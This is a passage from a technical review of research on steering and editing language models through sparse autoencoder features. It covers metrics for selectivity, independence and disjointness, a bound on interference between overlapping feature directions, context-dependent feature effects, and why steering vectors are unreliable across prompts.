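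Research on fact editing, which changes what a model has learned about a particular fact, assumes instead that a change to one fact should have "ripple effects" on the facts that follow from it. An edit that moves Paris to Japan without moving it to Asia is therefore incomplete. Huang and colleagues note that existing fact-editing benchmarks test whether an edit also changes the attributes it entails, whereas theirs tests whether one attribute can be changed without changing others. They describe the changes within the pairs of attributes that were hardest to separate as seemingly unavoidable ripple effects.

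The right standard depends on the purpose of the intervention. Testing whether a model has a separate country variable requires seeing whether the country can change alone, even if the result makes no geographical sense. But if the goal is for the model to reason correctly about a changed world, the consequences need to change as well, so a perfect Iso score for the country would be a defect.

Some side effects don't follow from the edit, though. Moving a city due east changes its longitude but not its latitude, so an edit to the longitude that also changes the latitude is a failure by either standard. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, a change of continent from Europe to Asia is consistent with the edit, but a change to Africa is not. The Iso score counts both changes as the same kind of error, so researchers would have to record the model's new answer to tell them apart.

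Editing each attribute and checking whether the other changes could also help identify the cause. If a model derives the continent from the country, changing the country should change the continent, but changing the continent should not change the country. If each edit changes the other attribute, overlapping directions or a poorly chosen feature would be a better explanation. This test could mislead, because a feature that hardly changes its own attribute would also appear to have no effect on the other.

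These ambiguities matter less for sentence properties such as tense and sentiment. A cheerful sentence can stay cheerful in the past tense, so if changing a tense feature also makes the text gloomier, the change in sentiment is an error in the intervention.

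## Separate features that still move the same concepts

A city's attributes change together partly because some entail others and partly because some often occur together. A sentence's tense, tone and topic don't entail one another, and an experimenter who generates the sentences can control how often, for example, the past tense occurs with a gloomy tone. Mueller and colleagues did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* to test whether a feature that responds to only one concept also changes only that concept. Most of the features they found responded to one concept, but steering them usually changed several.

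### Sentences with four known properties

The researchers wrote a grammar that generates sentences and labels each with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

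The four concepts vary independently by default. To correlate two of them, the researchers increased the share of training sentences in which both occur, such as positive sentences about science. They varied this correlation from 0 to 1 but kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a feature that mixed science with positive sentiment would do worse on the test.

They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. Besides the ReLU and Top-K designs, they used SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the labels and tested public SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

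### What the features detect

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether one feature tracks each concept. For every concept $z_j$, the researchers found the feature $f_{(j)}$ whose value correlated most with the label in the training data. They then averaged these features' correlations with the labels on the test sentences:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{corr}\left(f_{(j)}, z_j\right)$$

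A concept with several values, such as sentiment, gets a separate yes-or-no label for each value. An MCC of 1 means each concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly.

Probes scored much higher than SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, Top-K and SSAE generally did best, and the SSAE's score hardly changed even when the two concepts always occurred together. SAEs trained on the generated sentences did about as well as public SAEs. But the SAE scores were far from 1, and the MCC doesn't show why. A feature might mix several concepts, or a concept might depend on several features.

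To distinguish these cases, the researchers used four scores from a framework called DCI-ES.

| Score | What it measures | Result for the SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | Whether each feature helps to predict only one concept | High |
| Completeness | Whether a single feature is enough to predict each concept | Low |
| Informativeness | How accurately a classifier can predict the concepts from all the features | High |
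| Explicitness | Whether a simple classifier can do this | High |

The first two scores start from how heavily a classifier relies on each feature to predict each concept. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$. With $K$ concepts, the feature's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

With four concepts, a feature that helps to predict only tense scores 1. A feature with 90% of its importance on tense and 10% on sentiment scores 0.77, and one that is equally important for all four concepts scores 0. Completeness is the same formula applied to how important each feature is for predicting a single concept. In a dictionary of 100 features, a concept that depends equally on ten of them has a completeness of 0.5.

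Most features therefore responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. As classifiers were allowed to use more features, their performance generally levelled off at about ten, though those using ReLU SAEs needed more. SAE features scored higher on disentanglement than the entries of the original activations, so the SAEs had separated the concepts to some extent.

Mueller and colleagues predicted from these scores that steering would be selective. A feature might fail to control its own concept, because other features also represented that concept, but it should have little effect on other concepts.

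Even perfect scores wouldn't have guaranteed that changing a feature has the intended effect, because all the scores are computed from unedited activations. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates are equal but the model uses only one. A dictionary containing only the unused coordinate would score 1 on all four measures, yet changing that coordinate would do nothing.

### Independence, selectivity and disjointness

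To test the prediction, the researchers steered the best feature for each concept value and measured the change in every value's log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so they are 0 at a probability of 50% and rise without limit as the probability approaches 100%. Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ when someone steers the feature for value $i$. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own value with its effects on the values of other concepts:

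$$\text{Selectivity}(i) = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}$$

Independence compares the effect of a value's own feature with the effects that the features of other concepts have on it:

$$\text{Independence}(i) = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|}$$

Both sums leave out every value of the concept that $i$ belongs to, including $i$ itself, so either score can exceed 1. Leaving out the concept's other values makes sense because a sentence that becomes more positive should also become less negative. The two scores can differ. If the tense feature moves only tense, but the sentiment feature also moves tense, the tense feature is selective but tense isn't independent.

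Disjointness concerns two features at once. If $S_{i+j,\,i}$ is the change in value $i$ when someone steers the features for $i$ and $j$ together, the features are disjoint when

$$S_{i+j,\,i} = S_{ii} + S_{ji}$$

In other words, neither feature alters the effect of the other. Two features can meet this condition exactly and still not be selective, as a small example shows. An activation has two coordinates. The tense feature is the direction (1, 0) and fires only on past-tense sentences, while the sentiment feature is the direction (0, 1) and fires only on positive ones. The later layers use both:

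$$\text{log-odds of past} = 3x_1 + 2x_2 \qquad \text{log-odds of positive} = 2x_1 + 3x_2$$

| Edit | Change in "past" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the tense feature by 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Raise the sentiment feature by 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Raise both by 1 | 5 | 5 |

The features' directions are at right angles and their effects add exactly, but each feature still moves the unintended concept two-thirds as far as the intended one.

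A feature that responds only to tense could affect sentiment without making the model treat every past-tense sentence as more positive, if another feature cancels the effect. Suppose the tense feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2, and a third feature that also fires on past-tense sentences lowers them by 2. The two effects cancel in ordinary text, but not when only the tense feature is steered. This could happen in a real model if many features represent each concept, as the low completeness scores suggest, but it is only one possible explanation.

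### The steering results

Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data and kept the reconstruction error, so that only the edit could change the result. They then used a linear classifier on the model's last layer to estimate the log-odds of all eleven concept values. The table gives the average scores, with the best single feature or concept in brackets. "Correlation" is the correlation between the two linked concepts in the SAE's training data.

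| SAE | Correlation | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.76 (1.25) |
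| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.72 (1.21) |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the changes in unrelated values add up to four times the change in the intended one. A sentiment feature has eight unrelated values (two for voice, two for tense and four for domain), so each moves half as far as the intended value on average. If all the values moved equally, the score would be 0.125. At the best average in the table, 0.84, each unrelated value would move about 15% as far as the intended one. The best SSAE feature moved its intended value further than all the unrelated values combined.

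The ReLU scores probably understate what SAEs can do. On Gemma, the ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse, with about half of their features active at once, compared with less than 1% for the Top-K SAEs. The table also covers only SAEs trained on the generated sentences, not the public SAEs that most steering studies use.

Correlation in the SAE's training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the average selectivity in only two of the six comparisons. But the language model learned from ordinary text, in which the concepts are correlated. For instance, most fantasy stories are in the past tense, so a model that switches to fantasy may also switch to the past tense. Some of the side effects could therefore reflect what the model has learned about writing rather than a badly separated feature.

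Choosing features by their effects, using gradient attribution instead of correlation, made the effects of steering much larger but slightly reduced selectivity and independence. Gradient attribution doesn't account for side effects.

The effects of two features added almost perfectly. The researchers steered pairs of features at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. The sum predicted the joint effect with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE, where 1 is an exact prediction. So the low selectivity comes from the side effects each feature has on its own, not from interactions between features.

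### How much the scores depend on the test

A probe's readings can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. Mueller and colleagues found that their last-layer classifier identified each concept accurately and was at chance on the others, and concluded that the side effects probably came from the features rather than the classifier. But they tested it on ordinary sentences, and those results don't determine how a linear classifier responds to an edited activation. A large push in almost any direction will change all of the classifier's readings a little.

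*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a synthetic test in which a steering method had to change one variable and preserve another. As the two variables became more dependent, the error relative to the known correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206. A classifier missed this increase because it checked only the variable being changed, and it found the intended value at every level of dependence.

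Log-odds can also exaggerate small changes. A drop of 2, from 6 to 4, lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 98.2%, which few readers would notice in the text. A more direct test is to let the model write and then classify the text. The study includes a few such samples. Given "Once upon a time," and a science feature, Gemma wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. Given a positive-sentiment feature from an SAE whose training data always paired positive sentences with science, Pythia wrote about a material in an air-conditioning system. These samples are consistent with the measurements, but there are too few to estimate a rate.

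Steering at five times the maximum takes the model well outside its normal states, so features might be more selective at ordinary strengths. Selectivity is a ratio, so it wouldn't change if all the effects grew in proportion to the strength. The additivity result doesn't establish that they do, because two effects can add perfectly while each levels off or accelerates. Repeating the selectivity measurements at one times the maximum would be an easy way to check.

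The selectivity score also depends on how many concepts the researchers count. In the two-coordinate example, the tense feature has a selectivity of 3/2, or 1.5, which is higher than any in the table. If eight unrelated values each moved by 2, the same feature would score 3/16, or about 0.19. Adding concepts to the test can only lower the score, so scores from studies with different lists of concepts can't be compared.

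The sum also counts concepts with two values twice, because a shift towards the past tense is an equal shift away from the present. A sentiment feature that moves tense and voice as much as sentiment but does not affect domain would score 0.25, the same as one that moves all eight unrelated values half as far. The full table of effects is therefore more useful than the average. It would show, for example, whether a feature has one large side effect that an experimenter could correct.

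The evidence for disjointness is weaker than an $R^2$ of 1.00 suggests. Steering an SAE feature adds a vector to the activation, and steering two features adds the sum of their vectors, so their effects add unless a later step is nonlinear. Most of the SAEs edited a middle layer, which left several nonlinear layers before the classifier. But the SSAEs edited the last layer, whose activation is the classifier's input. The classifier's log-odds scores are linear in that activation, so the effects had to add. That leaves only the ReLU and Top-K results as evidence about how the model combines features. An $R^2$ can also stay high despite small interactions if the intended feature accounts for most of the change.

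Disjointness also doesn't show that features occupy separate parts of the activation. In a linear model, the effects of two features with exactly the same direction would add perfectly. Mueller and colleagues are still right that a lack of interaction between two features is not enough to make either of them selective.

### A bound on interference

If features interfere because their directions overlap, making the directions closer to orthogonal should reduce the effect that changing one feature has on the others. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) derived a bound on this interference and then trained an SAE to reduce it.

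Their model has $n$ features with values $\mathbf{z}$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \dots, \mathbf{d}_n$ of length one. The activation is the sum of these directions, weighted by the values. The later layers estimate each value by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, so the estimates $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ include interference from other features. A matrix $A$ then turns the estimates into logits, which gives $A\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ instead of the ideal output $A\mathbf{z}$.

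Now suppose someone raises feature $j$ by $\delta$. The estimate of every other feature $k$ changes by $\delta\,(\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_k)$, although its true value stays the same. To summarize these overlaps, Miller and colleagues use the mean self-coherence, which is the average squared dot product over all pairs:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} (\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_k)^2$$

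They measure the mismatch as the squared distance between the ideal and actual output probabilities after the edit. Averaged over all the features someone might edit, it satisfies

$$\text{mismatch} \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A\|^2 \left( \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}\|^2 + \delta^2 (n-1)\,\mu \right)$$

Here $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can lengthen a vector. The first term in the brackets is the error before the edit, and the second is the error the edit adds. The factor of ½ is ¼ times 2. The distance between two sets of probabilities is at most half the distance between their logits, and squaring that half gives the ¼. The 2 comes from separating the two errors.

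There is a limit to how small the second term can get, because $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions have to overlap when $n$ is larger than $m$. A result known as the Welch bound implies that

$$(n-1)\,\mu \geq \frac{n}{m} - 1$$

The SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, so the left side is at least 27.4. Random directions would give about 28.4, only 4% above that minimum. A penalty on overlap can stop trained features from clustering, but if all the features stay in use, it can't make them much more orthogonal on average than random directions.

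The theorem gives a reason to try orthogonal features, but these numbers make its guarantee too weak to be useful for a real model. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2. With a value of 27.4, the bound falls below 2 only if $\|A\|\,\delta$ is less than about 0.38, so it is informative only for edits that barely change the logits. Actual interference may be much smaller than the bound, partly because the theory doesn't account for a Top-K SAE discarding weak readings. In a simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, Miller and colleagues found that less overlap did reduce the mismatch, though the bound was loose.

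### Swapping names in mathematics problems

Miller and colleagues added a penalty to the SAE's loss for the squared dot product of every pair of directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|}{\|\mathbf{x}\|} + \lambda \sum_{j<k} (\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_k)^2$$

To save computation, they applied it to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step. They placed the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, so that all information had to pass through it. They then froze the feature directions and fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems. Because this let the model adapt to the new features, the method is a way to build a more controllable model rather than to interpret an existing one.

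For the main test, they found 12 features for men's names and took 30 school mathematics problems with a male character. In each problem, they switched off the feature for the character's name wherever it appeared and inserted the feature for one of the other 11 names, which gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 10^{-4}$), the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems didn't differ significantly.

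Labels remained an imperfect guide to what a feature would do. One feature fired on words about aquariums. When the researchers inserted it in place of "Mike", the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages of letters a year.

As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the correct answers are weak evidence that the edits were isolated, because changing a character's name doesn't change the arithmetic. A harder test would change something the answer depends on, such as the number of friends who receive a letter, and check that the model updates the result and nothing else.

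The researchers also measured side effects more directly, with two metrics. ROUGE-L recall is the share of the original answer's tokens that appear in the same order in the new answer, so higher is better. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the set of active features differs between the two answers, so lower is better.

| | No penalty | $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ |
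|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |

Both measures of side effects were worse at the two weaker penalties and only slightly better at the strongest. If overlapping directions were the main source of side effects, both measures should have improved steadily as the penalty rose. Success at inserting the new name did rise with each increase in the penalty. Orthogonality mainly made the intended change more reliable here, and it reduced side effects slightly at most.

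The gain in name swapping seems real, since the researchers found the same trend in Llama 3.2 1B, where the strongest penalties also made it easier to remove the old name. For animal names in Gemma, though, the success rate was about the same with and without the penalty (93.4% and 90.6%). The researchers trained only one SAE for each penalty, so chance in training could explain part of the difference between penalties. The model with the strongest penalty used only about two-thirds as many features as the one without a penalty. A smaller set of features has less need to overlap, so a smaller dictionary with no penalty might achieve some of the same improvement.

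### Why orthogonal features can still be unselective

The theorem compares an edit with its ideal version, in which the feature changes and all the other features keep their values. It doesn't require the ideal edit to affect only one concept. That depends on the matrix $A$, which can connect one feature to any number of outputs. The example with tense and sentiment fits the theorem perfectly: the directions are orthogonal, $\mu$ is zero and there is no mismatch. But

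$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the tense feature still changes sentiment. The theorem counts this as part of the correct output.

As with the country and language of a city, changing a feature leaves a concept unchanged only if the feature's direction is orthogonal to the direction that later layers use for that concept. The penalty makes features more orthogonal to one another, but this helps only to the extent that later layers use each concept's own feature and no others. First names may be an unusually favourable case, because a feature for "Jake" mainly needs to make the word "Jake" more likely, while tense and sentiment affect many words at once.

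*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) provides some evidence on how much overlap matters. Duan steered 300 SAE features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer moved noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the logits. If overlap were the main cause of side effects, features in crowded parts of the dictionary should have the most. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 small, but the best predictor was a feature's direct effect on the logits in Pythia-70M and the geometry of the encoder in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.1 8B, geometry and direct effects on the logits were both strong predictors. These are correlations across different models and SAEs, so they don't isolate a cause, but they are evidence against overlapping feature directions as a general explanation.

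Such predictions may still help in choosing features. In GPT-2 small and Llama, the features that Duan's method ranked cleanest had fewer side effects on new text than those it ranked messiest. The benefit was partial in Gemma, and the result for Pythia was inconclusive. The method can find the better features in a dictionary, but it doesn't make any of them more selective.

When the effects of features add, researchers who have measured how far each feature moves each concept can combine features so that the side effects cancel, as in the corrected edit to a city's country. In the two-coordinate example, raising the tense feature by 3 and lowering the sentiment feature by 2 changes the log-odds of "past" by $9 - 4 = 5$ and those of "positive" by $6 - 6 = 0$. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* mentions an existing method, SAE-TS, that uses a linear approximation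 to reduce the side effects of steering a feature. Such a correction covers only the concepts that researchers have measured. It also relies on effects measured on one set of prompts, so it will fail on prompts where the features have different effects.

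## One feature, different effects in different contexts

Someone who steers a feature usually chooses a direction and a strength once, then applies both to prompts they haven't seen. The edit is always the same, but later layers process it together with the rest of the prompt, so its effect can be strong in one prompt, absent in another and reversed in a third.

### Why the same edit has different effects

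In the MLPs of Gemma and Llama, each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the activation. In a simplified version, the neuron's output is $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ is the feature someone edits and $x_2$ depends on the rest of the prompt. Raising $x_1$ by 1 then changes the output by $x_2$, so the same edit raises the output by 2 when $x_2$ is 2, has no effect when $x_2$ is 0, and lowers the output by 1 when $x_2$ is −1.

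Attention and normalization also make an edit's effect depend on context. Attention carries an edit from one token to later tokens only to the extent that they attend to it. Normalization rescales the whole activation, so the same edit has less effect when the activation has a large norm. The size of the edit matters too. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) reports that the later layers of Llama 2 7B amplify a tiny random change but damp a larger change in the same direction.

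Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for how much an edit $\mathbf{v}$ promotes a concept in a given context. Let $P$ be the total probability of the tokens that express the concept, and let $\mathbf{r}$ be a list with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token. Let $J$ be the matrix of gradients that turns a small change in the activation into changes in the logits. Then, to first order,

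$$\Delta P \approx \underbrace{\sigma(J\mathbf{v})}_{\text{capacity}} \times \underbrace{\sigma(\mathbf{r})}_{\text{responsiveness}} \times \underbrace{\text{corr}(\mathbf{r}, J\mathbf{v})}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The standard deviations $\sigma$ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. Capacity measures how much the edit changes the logits, and alignment measures whether it raises the logits of the concept's tokens more than those of other likely tokens. Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 when the concept has a probability of 50% but only 0.03 when it has a probability of 0.1%. All three factors depend on the prompt, even though $\mathbf{v}$ doesn't.

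To test the formula, Shafran and Geva used difference-in-means vectors to steer four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text. For each factor, they compared the highest quarter of cases with the lowest. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the edit suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The formula multiplies the three factors, so it predicts a smaller effect when any of them is low, and the experiment adds evidence that real edits follow this prediction. They also compared cases with the same model, layer and concept, so the steering direction was the same and only the passage and the token position differed.

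The researchers also calculated the best direction for promoting a concept in each context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers. A direction from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers. However, a direction averaged over many contexts could transfer better, because one optimised for a single context may depend on quirks of that context.

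### Removing one feature in many contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures this variation for individual SAE features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) collected up to 64 contexts in which each feature was active. In each context, they ran the rest of the model twice, first with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, then with the feature removed from that reconstruction. The effect $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i$ of removing the feature in context $i$ is the second run's logits minus the first's. The two runs differ only in that feature, so the SAE's reconstruction error can't account for the result.

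Removing a feature subtracts a multiple of its decoder direction, so the edit itself points the same way in every context. Any difference in the direction of the logit changes must come from the later layers. Plotted as points in a space with one dimension per token, the effects form a cloud, and the researchers tested whether it lies along a single direction. They scaled each effect to length one, $\mathbf{v}_i = \boldsymbol{\Delta}_i / \|\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i\|$, and averaged the dot products over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

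$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

The score is 1 when every effect points the same way and near 0 when the effects point in unrelated directions. The table shows three made-up effects of removing a France feature, with only two tokens in the vocabulary.

| Prompt asks for | Change in "France" | Change in "French" | Direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
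| The country of Paris | −5 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| The country and language of Paris | −6 | −8 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| The language of Paris | 0 | −2 | (0, −1) |

The dot products of the three pairs are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, so $C = 1.4/3 \approx 0.47$. Hoang and colleagues require a score of at least 0.80 for a single direction, so this feature would fail, although every removal lowers the logit of a word connected with France. (They also require at least eight contexts.)

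If a cloud fails this test, the researchers check whether the effects point in opposite directions along one line, form a few clusters, or lie in a subspace with few dimensions. They call a cloud diffuse if it spreads over many dimensions. If it fits none of their categories, they record its geometry as undefined.

### Features for facts and features for operations

A feature for France might help the model in the same way across many prompts, because the fact it carries doesn't change. A feature that helps the model copy a word has a different effect in each prompt, because the word to copy changes. Hoang and colleagues call the first kind "value-like" and the second "pointer-like". This report uses the terms "fact features" and "operation features".

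The experiments used ReLU, Top-K and Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. A Matryoshka SAE's features form nested sets, each of which can reconstruct the activation. The fact features are those that *SAEBench*'s mask for RAVEL selected for changing a city's country.

The operation features came from four tasks that give the model its instructions or examples in the prompt:

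- copying the word that followed an earlier appearance of a random sequence
- matching groups of words to arbitrary labels
- completing rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin"
- translating words after seeing a few examples

The translation task is a hybrid, because the model also has to know the foreign words. A feature was selected for a task if it was active in at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly and was similarly common across prompt templates and mappings. These criteria gave 239 selections over the four tasks and three SAEs, 57 of them from translation. A feature that met the criteria for two tasks counts twice.

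| | Operation features, all SAEs | Fact features, ReLU | Fact features, Top-K | Fact features, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With enough evidence | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Low-dimensional | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Opposite directions or clusters | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Single directions are rare in every column, making up about 1.3% of the operation features and between 0.1% and 1.2% of the fact features. Carrying a stable fact therefore doesn't seem to give a feature a single stable effect. Low-dimensional effects are more common among the fact features (14% to 36%) than among the operation features (about 1%).

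Hoang and colleagues attribute the diffuse effects to the changing answers, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require changes to different logits. This is plausible, but the rule for selecting features makes diffuse effects hard to avoid. A feature that is active in 90% of copying prompts, each with a different answer, can't help much by always promoting the same tokens.

The label "fact feature" is also loose. The mask for the ReLU SAE selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and they are unlikely to all represent countries. We therefore can't infer much from the low share of single directions about the few features someone would choose to steer a country.

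### Inconsistent effects can still matter

Operation features affect the model's performance. Hoang and colleagues simultaneously removed all the features selected for a task, then retested the model on examples it had answered correctly, so its accuracy before the removal was 100%. The table shows its accuracy after the removal and, in brackets, its average accuracy after removing equally large random sets of similarly active features.

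| Task | ReLU | Top-K | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Matching labels | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Invented rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing nine Top-K features made the model fail on more than 80% of the label-matching examples. This result is for whole sets of features, so some individual features may contribute nothing.

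A feature can have a consistent effect on behaviour without a consistent direction in the logits. Suppose removing a copying feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 when the answer is "apple", and the logit of "car" by 2 when the answer is "car". The two effects are at right angles, so $C$ is 0, yet both make the correct answer less likely. Editing such a feature would reliably disrupt copying but couldn't make the model write a particular word. To find features like this, researchers would have to measure each edit's effect on the logit of the correct answer as well as on the logits of fixed tokens.

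### How far the result extends

The threshold of 0.80 is strict. Across many contexts, the individual effects of a feature with score $C$ have an average cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{C}$ with their mean direction. A feature with a score of 0.6 would fail the test, although its average similarity of about 0.77 might well be consistent enough for steering. The large "undefined" group could include many such features, and Hoang and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to it.

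Duan's study of side effects suggests that a looser threshold wouldn't change the result much, at least in Gemma. Duan added each feature's direction to activations in Wikipedia text and measured the average similarity between the individual logit changes and their mean, ignoring the sign. The table gives the averages for groups of features, along with the number of layers after the edit.

| Model | Layers after the edit | Average similarity |
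|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

A similarity of 0.2 corresponds to a $C$ of at most about 0.04, far below any reasonable threshold. Duan's contexts included some in which the feature was off, which may have lowered the figures. The effects are much more consistent when few layers remain, as one would expect if those layers cause the variation. But the models also differ in size and in their SAEs, so the number of remaining layers may not fully explain the difference in consistency.

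This makes the choice of layer an important limit of the study by Hoang and colleagues, which covers only layer 12 of one small model. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to make the same model say Paris on prompts whose answer was London. The steering vector worked at layer 22 but had no effect at the middle layer. Across 24 concepts and five models, steering tended to work best for concepts that the logit lens could read accurately at some layer. In Gemma, the lens could read none of the five main types of concept before layer 16. Fact features from a later layer might therefore have more consistent effects. But later layers aren't always better, since Ronge and colleagues got their best results in Llama's middle layers.

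### Steering that moves some prompts the wrong way

Before anyone measured effect clouds, researchers had found that a steering vector's effect can differ greatly between prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-in-means vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. They measured how much steering raised the logit of the answer that showed the intended behaviour, relative to the other answer. In several sets, steering lowered this relative logit on almost half of the questions.

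The format of the test helps to explain this figure. The intended answer is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B". If the later layers were linear, adding a fixed vector would change the difference between the logits of "A" and "B" by the same amount in every prompt. This would shift the model toward the intended answer on half of the questions and away from it on the other half. So a steering vector can succeed on this test only if its effect depends on the prompt. A feature with a perfect agreement score would be useless on this test, and a vector that merely promotes one of the letters would be expected to have a failure rate near one half.

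Tan and colleagues found that some behaviours were easier to steer when the intended answer was "A", and others when it was "B", even though they had balanced the letters when they made the vectors. In many sets, though, these biases left most of the variation unexplained. When the researchers added instructions to the prompt, the vectors usually still worked, but less well on average.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with 36 of these behaviours. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all questions, with rates from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. It was more reliable when the difference between the activations for the two answers pointed in a similar direction across training examples. It was also more reliable when the activations for the two answers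 were clearly separated along the steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that this separation also predicts successful steering in other families of models.

This suggests a problem with the vector as well as with the later layers. If the training differences point in many directions, their average represents none of them well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model tested on multiple-choice questions.

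SAE features also respond irregularly as steering strength increases. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered selected features at three strengths on multiple-choice questions. The effect grew at each step in only 51.8% of 8,256 feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for random active features. The right strength for one question is therefore a poor guide to the right strength for the next.

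### Which part of the vector causes the trouble

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace much of the unreliability to a small part of the steering vector. They looked for the 15 directions along which the model's loss curves most sharply as the vector changes. The vector's components in these directions typically account for only 1–5% of its squared length, but removing them made the vector steer generated text better in all 25 conditions tested, across three models and three behaviours.

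The researchers' explanation, that later layers amplify these directions differently for each input, fits some of the results better than others. When they steered with only the sharp part, between 53% and 100% of inputs went the wrong way, depending on the condition. An erratic effect would produce a rate near 50%. But the rate for refusal in Llama was 100%, which means that the sharp part was consistently wrong there.

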